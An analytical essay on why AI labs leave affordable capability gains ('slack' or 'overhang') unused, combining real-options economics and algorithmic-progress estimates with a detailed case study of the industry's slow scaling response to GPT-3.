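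Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10% interest the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year, it can build only if the price rises:

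0.5 × ($1,500 − $800/1.1) = $386.

The $1,500 is today's value of earning $150 a year from next year onwards. By waiting, the company loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of owning an $800 factory worth only $550. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

Hedging does not change the decision. Even if the company could use futures contracts to remove all the risk from the widget price, building now would still be worth $300 and waiting $386. Limits to arbitrage that come from risk are different, because a perfect hedge lets traders correct the mispricing.

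A bond trader has less reason to wait than an AI lab, because she can usually resell the bond if she changes her mind, while the lab can't resell the computing time it spent on a training run. Chips fall in between. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price.

### A cost that falls sixfold a year

In Pindyck's example, the company waits for news about the price. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) covers the case where the project's cost also changes. In AI, project costs have been falling quickly, so waiting can be profitable even if a lab learns nothing new about demand.

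Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, then related a model's capability score, C, to the amount of computing used to train it, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The computing needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

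e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues could measure k for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

Suppose a capability costs $600 million to train today and, if the price of computing stays the same, will cost about $100 million in a year. Building now costs $500 million more, or $509 million with interest at 10%, so it is more profitable than waiting only if a year's lead is worth more than that. The threshold varies much less than the rate of improvement. Before interest, it is $400 million if costs fall threefold and $590 million if they fall sixtyfold, because waiting can never save more than the original $600 million.

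But a lab can also wait less than a year. Suppose the capability would earn $50 million a month until a fixed date, when something better replaces it.

| When the lab builds | Training cost | Income given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| In 4 months | $330 million | $200 million | $530 million |
| In 12 months | $100 million | $600 million | $700 million |

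Building now beats waiting a year, but waiting four months beats both. If costs fall by a factor of g each year and the capability earns v a year, the best moment to build, ignoring interest, is when the cost has fallen to

v / ln g.

For the $600 million capability, this gives the following waits:

| Yearly fall in cost | Earns $10 million a month | Earns $50 million a month | Earns $100 million a month |
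|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 19 months | 1 month | Build now |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4 months | Build now |
| Ninefold | 13 months | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Sixtyfold | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The ninefold rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for the models with the most efficient training methods, which were not always the most capable models. The other two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It cites earlier research that found a threefold yearly fall between 2012 and 2023, and gives its own estimate of a 16- to 60-fold fall a year for 2023–2025.

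A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that MIRI's result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing, so the next models to reach the same level looked far cheaper to train. That comparison is still relevant to a lab deciding whether to go first or second, because the lab may save more by letting a wasteful rival go first than by waiting for the whole field's methods to improve.

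Waiting can therefore leave visible slack unused for months, or for a year or two if the capability earns little. Different capabilities become worth building at different times, so labs would probably stay a fairly steady distance behind what is possible rather than let a large overhang build up.

If training methods suddenly stopped improving, labs would have no reason to wait. They would immediately build every postponed capability that could pay for itself, so a slowdown in research could cause a brief burst of better models. Costs fall only because labs keep experimenting, so they would fall more slowly if every lab waited for the others.

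### When a rival may build first

A company that fears a rival has less time to wait before investing. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple ways to model this, as a higher steady cost of waiting or as a risk of sudden loss. In both models, the company invests earlier.

Suppose the first lab to offer the $600 million capability also wins loyal customers worth $400 million. If a rival has a 10% chance of offering it first each month, waiting a month costs the lab an expected $40 million on top of the $50 million in lost income. That $90 million total is more than the $83 million drop in training cost in the first month, so the lab should build now.

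Assuming a fixed 10% chance leaves out the rival's planning. If the lab intends to build in month four, the rival can win the $400 million by building in month three, which gives the lab a reason to choose month two. Building today costs only $70 million more than building at the ideal time. Both labs would pay that for a chance at $400 million, so neither waits. Christiano's argument that six months of early profit justifies moving first depends on a prize of this kind.

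Competition can also lengthen the wait, because it reduces what a capability earns. If two labs will share the market, each earning $25 million a month, and the first gains no loyal customers, the most profitable wait rises from four months to more than eight. Leads last about seven weeks and customers switch easily, so labs have less reason to rush than they would if the first one kept its customers for years.

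Labs also delay for reasons other than profit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that in late November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. If the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by almost a fifth in six weeks, which offsets part of the commercial loss, but a delay that long uses up most of a typical lead over competitors.

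### Buildings, staff and experiments

A lab that decides to build a data centre may wait years for it, as Meta will, or face late deliveries, as Microsoft has. Companies therefore have to order data centres before they know which models they will train there. But because the same chips can run whatever method turns out best, a company can build data centres at record speed and still postpone a particular training run until it becomes cheaper.

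Skilled staff are scarce too, since few people have run training at the largest scale. AI is easing this shortage by writing code and preparing experiments. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that this shifts the pressure onto hardware, because researchers still need computing time, power and clean data to test their ideas. He notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold productivity gain, while METR found that the company's overall progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their gains, but having to queue experiments for chips would also produce a gap like this.

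Some of those experiments can't be small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses training methods that help little, or even do harm, in small models but help a lot in large ones. His example is "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. In his made-up numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested it only at the smaller size would probably drop it. To find the larger gain, the lab has to repeat the test at several sizes, and each larger test ties up more chips.

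A lab that waits a year for the $600 million capability expects to train it with a sixth of the computing. Some of the new methods will help less at that smaller scale, so the real saving may be less than sixfold. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of improvement could depend on scale, but they did not have enough data to test this in detail.

### How much slack needs new data centres

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed more than extra computing to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released this year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

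That is not much computing by current standards. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100 from 2022, then 100,000 of them need

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of roughly that size in 2024. Most of this year's Claude models could therefore have been trained in buildings that already existed two years ago, if Anthropic had known the methods.

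One commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than this figure. The figure also excludes the chips that serve customers and those that researchers use to find better methods. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Ho and colleagues' data, which end in 2025, suggest a more even split. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 of that, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

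If methods keep improving at anything like this rate, they may provide some capabilities sooner than new data centres can. Suppose a lab wants a capability that needs ten times its current chips, and a data centre of that size will open in two and a half years. If methods improved sixfold a year, the lab could reach the same capability on its existing chips in 15 months, or in 25 months if they improved threefold. The data centre would get there first only if the yearly gain were below about 2.5-fold. Even if it opened later, the data centre would still be useful, because the lab could run the better methods on ten times as many chips.

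### Slack that closes slowly and slack that closes fast

Visible slack lasts longest when using it requires more chips than anyone has yet connected, because construction takes years even after a company has decided to go ahead and found the money. Meta may be confident that a much larger training run would produce a better model, but it cannot start one in Louisiana or Texas until its new data centres there open. Rivals can watch them being built, so Meta cannot easily surprise anyone.

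Slack closes much faster when closing it requires only a new method on existing machines. In 2024 and 2025, for example, labs used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train models to reason through problems step by step. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. Before researchers worked out the method, there was no slack to use. Then o1 showed rivals that the method worked, and several released their own reasoning models within months.

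Even this did not produce a sudden leap across the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, but o1 did not appear until September, so they cannot explain the start of the acceleration.

OpenAI may have chosen to leave some of this slack unused. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, predicted text better after its initial training than o3 did, but it had no reasoning training and scored only 137. If reasoning training had added the same 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3, GPT-4.5 would have reached 159. OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. It charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and reasoning models generate a lot of text in training and in use, so improving a smaller model was probably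 the better investment. OpenAI may also have trained a reasoning version privately and found that it gained fewer than 22 points.

A similar gap may exist now. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that text prediction in OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models can do. Researchers disagree about the reason. The later stages of training may not have caught up, in which case a better method could raise capability quickly without new data centres. Alternatively, text prediction may have become a poor guide to useful ability.

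Labs that close slack quickly eventually run into the same physical limits. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to keep expanding reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two more years before running short of computing power. A lab can also get a large one-time improvement by putting far more of its existing chips into a single model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have done this with Claude Mythos, which is priced at about five times as much as earlier models and so may be about five times as large. Anthropic would need five times as many chips again, or a better method, to take another step of that size.

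## The slow response to GPT-3 as a test of the analogy

Most of the examples of slack so far have been hypothetical. The best-documented real case began in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. In July, the researcher Andy Jones asked on LessWrong whether AI was already in an overhang. He put a price on the unused opportunity and predicted when companies would take it, so his claims can be checked against later events.

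### A hundred times larger, within months

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects, very roughly $100 billion in all. He thought one of them could easily spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger. Google's sister company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars, which were much further from making money.

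His estimate of the price started from the petaflop-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. At the price of the chips OpenAI had used, a petaflop-day cost about $1,000, so a hundredfold increase would cost

100 × 3,640 × $1,000 = $364 million.

In theory, the cheapest suitable chips could do the same work for about $9 million. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks ruled this out, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

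The likely gain from larger models was public too, because OpenAI researchers had published "scaling laws" before GPT-3 that related a model's errors to its size and training. GPT-3 performed about as well as those laws predicted. Jones therefore expected Google, Facebook and others to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months". The only obstacle Jones saw was that executives regarded language models as "cutesy blue-sky research".

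Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he had, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed that companies could afford far larger models, but wrote that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

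### What the labs built

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was the quickest to respond. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where the researchers could compare them. DeepMind dated the model December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but kept it private for a year. Fortune (2021) covered the announcement on 8 December 2021.

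Gopher matched GPT-3's scale but went little beyond it. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Gopher read 300 billion tokens, so it needed

6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10^23 operations,

about 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind had also started before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the team, said that it began scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

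Other companies also built models of about GPT-3's size. Israel's AI21 Labs announced one in August 2021, and Meta released a deliberate replica in May 2022. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted two models trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

The largest models grew more slowly than Jones had expected. In the table below, the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI estimates, both labeled "low-precision". The figures for Megatron-Turing and PaLM are calculated from the rule of six operations. The last two columns extend the trends Epoch AI found in data from before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year among notable models, and 6.9-fold a year among models that ranked in the top ten at release.

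| Model | Released | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 | At 3.2-fold a year | At 6.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 9 × 10^23 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | 26 | 220 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 159 | 60 | 900 |

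Gemini Ultra, released 42 months after GPT-3, was the first of these models to use more than 100 times GPT-3's training compute. If the record grew at a constant rate between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, it reached 100 times GPT-3 after about 38 months, in July 2023, having grown about 4.3-fold a year on average. At the rates of the two older trends, this would have taken 48 months and 29 months. Jones later said that 18 months was the longest period he would count as "measured in months". Reaching 100 times GPT-3 in that time would have required growth of more than 21-fold a year.

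These dates are approximate, because even the estimates that Epoch AI calls "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, or about nine months of growth at this pace. But no plausible error could account for the difference between three years and the burst that Jones expected.

Growth was uneven within those three years. PaLM reached eight times GPT-3's scale after 22 months, and GPT-4 reached eight times PaLM's scale 11 months later. Companies may have been catching up on growth they had postponed. But so few models set records that one early or late release could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, months before its release.

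Training costs also grew more slowly than the computing used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about 16-fold over 38 months, so falling prices account for much of the hundredfold increase in computing.

### Believing in scale

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that Google's two AI laboratories in 2020, DeepMind and Google Brain, had the chips, money and staff to build something like GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". OpenAI's leaders thought a simple network would become steadily more capable if trained on a much larger scale. Gwern thought that Google Brain cared too much about near-term products such as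 Google Translate to gamble on this, and that DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time and would spend heavily only once a part had been shown to work.

OpenAI had less to lose from such a gamble. It could not match DeepMind's budget or headcount, so it had little chance of winning with DeepMind's approach.

Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. DeepMind could therefore pay for about half of GPT-3's computing more than two years earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepMind's readiness, because AlphaGo Zero used most of its computing to play simulated games, and many separate games are easier to spread across chips than one enormous network.

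*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, gives a similar account. It argues that DeepMind clearly had the skill and resources, but had no target like those in Go and protein folding, and that nobody knew how long a language model would have to train before the results became interesting. DeepMind also rewarded publication in elite journals, whose academic reviewers tended to reject this sort of work as "just engineering". Unlike Gwern, the author had inside knowledge of DeepMind, but wrote after ChatGPT's success, when it was easy to see which bet had been right.

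On 26 October 2020, Gwern noted that 152 days had passed without any model coming near GPT-3, and he doubted that Google's laboratories were secretly working on a successor. DeepMind had Gopher by that December. He was right that DeepMind was not attempting a hundredfold leap, but he underestimated how quickly it would change direction.

He updated his view in May 2022 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, where he wrote that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that both Google laboratories now made scaling a priority, although most researchers still had no interest in it. He also blamed the pandemic for distracting people and a chip shortage for holding up research. He thought the field could later make up delays caused by individuals or the economy if hardware kept improving in the meantime, "creating an overhang".

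Gwern then predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI proved him wrong within months by launching ChatGPT in November 2022. He later called ChatGPT the "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. Google merged its two laboratories and had them build a competitor, Gemini. In 2025 Gwern added that the arms race he had wondered about in 2020 had "roughly" happened.

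### Chips, text, customers and secrets

Disbelief was not the only obstacle. Suppose a company had wanted to finish Jones's hundredfold run in 90 days. At the chip speed he assumed, it would have needed

364,000 petaflop-days / (90 days × 0.03 petaflops per chip) = about 135,000 chips,

all working on the same model. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 such processors, built for OpenAI and among the largest in the world. Jones was right that the technology companies had the money, but they could not have bought and connected that many chips within months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters of chips, which take time to build, as probably the biggest single reason for the growth in training computing since 2018.

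By the same calculation, Microsoft's 10,000 processors could have trained, in 90 days and without any new construction, a model with about seven times the computing used for GPT-3. OpenAI needed the machine for other work too, but no known model reached that scale until PaLM in April 2022. This sevenfold gap lasted nearly two years and is a better example of visible slack than Jones's hundredfold gap.

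Training at this scale was also difficult. Rae and colleagues report that a memory-saving method worked well on a model with 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7.1 billion. After training Gopher, they found that their number format had rounded away many small updates, so parts of the network had stopped learning. They could not afford to train it again. Even so, DeepMind had Gopher seven months after GPT-3, and Meta's replica took a core team of about 11 people roughly 78 days. Engineering problems could easily delay a company by a year, but they do not explain why so few companies tried.

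Uncertainty about data gave companies a better reason to hesitate. The scaling laws implied that they would stop holding at about 10,000 petaflop-days, less than three times the computing used for GPT-3, because models would run short of useful text. One of Jones's readers raised this objection at the time. DeepMind had plenty of text, and trained Gopher on less than 13% of the tokens it had collected. But in March 2022 it showed that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, was trained on more than four times as much text, and clearly did better with about the same computing. A company that had rushed into a hundredfold larger run in 2020 would have trained too large a model on too little text.

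It was also unclear who would pay for a bigger model. Jones thought GPT-3's economic value was obvious, but another reader asked what the applications were. A third participant saw at least a 30% chance that extra scale would not be worth its cost, but argued that the remaining chance of a trillion-dollar technology would still justify spending $1 billion. That argument depends on how much of the value the first company could keep. Later estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, more than Jones thought. The computing for Meta's replica two years later cost an estimated $1.7 million, so followers could get much the same model for about a seventh of the cost.

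Secrecy makes the response look slower than it was. Gopher stayed private for a year and GPT-4 for about seven months, and Rahman and colleagues warn that labs may never announce some large models. But OpenAI also trained GPT-3 before publishing it, so measuring between training dates would shorten the interval by much less than a year. A secret model 100 times larger than GPT-3 in 2021 would also have needed a cluster that nobody is known to have had.

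### The financial limits applied to GPT-3

A shortage of capital cannot explain Google's delay. Before AI21 Labs announced its GPT-3-sized model, it had raised about $34.5 million, less than Google spent on research in a day. OpenAI had less capital than Google. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and Jones's $364 million run would have used more than a third of that.

The people most convinced of the opportunity therefore had limited money, unlike the companies that were not convinced. Shleifer and Vishny's theory starts from the same split. But in their model investors withdraw money after a loss, whereas GPT-3 was a success and Google had lost nothing on it.

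Noise-trader risk fits even less well. Google did not have to sell a larger model to anyone, because it could have used one to improve search or advertising. A researcher at Google did depend on other people's opinions, since managers could give her chips to another team halfway through a project. But that is a problem of persuasion within a company, and a change in investor sentiment would not have solved it.

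The theory of costly information comes closer to explaining the slow response. A company could learn what a much larger model would do only by paying to train one. A manager who gave a $364 million training run a 50% chance of success would need a payoff of at least $728 million, while one who gave it a 2% chance would need more than $18 billion. OpenAI and Google could therefore read the same papers and reach opposite decisions without either miscalculating.

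Grossman and Stiglitz's model leaves out this kind of disagreement. GPT-3's public success should have narrowed it quickly but did not. Gwern thought standard tests largely missed what was new about GPT-3, such as its ability to learn a task from a few examples. Many researchers read the paper and saw moderately better scores at an enormous price.

The option to wait also explains part of the delay. Computing was getting cheaper and training methods were improving, so a sceptical company lost little by letting OpenAI go first, as long as it could catch up later. Waiting was reasonable for Google in 2020, but it looked much riskier once ChatGPT had a huge audience.

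### Telling the explanations apart

Companies' internal records would settle much of this. If managers turned down requests for chips because they doubted that larger models would be any better, Gwern is right. If they approved the projects and the training runs failed, engineering mattered more. Sales forecasts from 2020 and 2021 would show whether executives believed in the technology but saw no business in it.

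Companies learned a great deal about demand from ChatGPT but very little about scaling, because it was a modest improvement on models that OpenAI already sold. If doubts about revenue had been the main obstacle, Google's largest models should have grown noticeably faster after November 2022. Gemini Ultra came out 13 months later, but Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that it broke with Google's earlier trend. Google had also trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed. Both facts suggest that Google's laboratories had accepted the scientific case for scaling by early 2022, and that ChatGPT mainly changed what Google was willing to release.

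Staff departures would also be useful evidence. If companies responded slowly because they doubted scaling, researchers who favoured it should have left for companies that would give them chips. They would have had less reason to leave if the problem was a lack of chips.

### How each side did

Yudkowsky can point to a sevenfold improvement that went unused for almost two years, even though it was public, affordable and possible on an existing machine. The companies best placed to use it employed some of the world's leading AI researchers. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that valuable problems attract plenty of effort, unless "valuable" means valued by the people who control the budget.

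Christiano's side did better on the pace of progress. Jones, who saw an overhang, expected a sudden leap, but growth was about 4.3-fold a year, between the two trends from before GPT-3. In his 2021 discussion with Shulman, Yudkowsky took the gradual view to imply that somebody should invest $120 million in training GPT-4 by about May 2022. OpenAI finished training it that August, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had cost more than $100 million. Shulman predicted in the same discussion that spending on the largest models would keep rising, but more slowly than when they cost less than $1 million.

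Shulman's argument about a normal rate of blunders fits the case best, because companies kept ignoring good ideas at about the usual rate and the earlier trend continued. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that the real overhang came earlier, between about 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small for the computing power available and researchers could scale them up quickly on modest clusters. Growth slowed once larger models required dedicated machines. On that account, most of the slack that anyone could have used quickly was gone before Jones wrote his post.

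There was still slack after Gemini Ultra passed the hundredfold mark, because budgets had grown and chips had improved in the meantime. In 2020, Jones had thought that even a thousandfold increase was within reach, at about $1 billion per model. The first model known to have passed a thousandfold was Grok 3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used nearly 1,500 times as much computing as GPT-3, which is still less than fivefold growth a year.

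### One famous case

GPT-3 became a famous example of slack because larger language models turned out to work. In late 2017, someone could have argued just as reasonably that Google could afford a version of AlphaGo Zero 100 times larger. Nobody is known to have built one, and Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing program even at AlphaGo Zero's scale. Hardly anyone calls this a missed opportunity, because few people think the larger version would have been worth the money. Counting only the neglected ideas that later succeeded makes companies look more foolish than they were.

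One case also cannot show how long slack usually lasts or how often it ends in a jump. To estimate these, researchers would need a list of affordable improvements that people identified before anyone knew whether they would work, including the ones that failed. Each would need a price and a deadline. Jones's post belongs on such a list because he specified both in July 2020.
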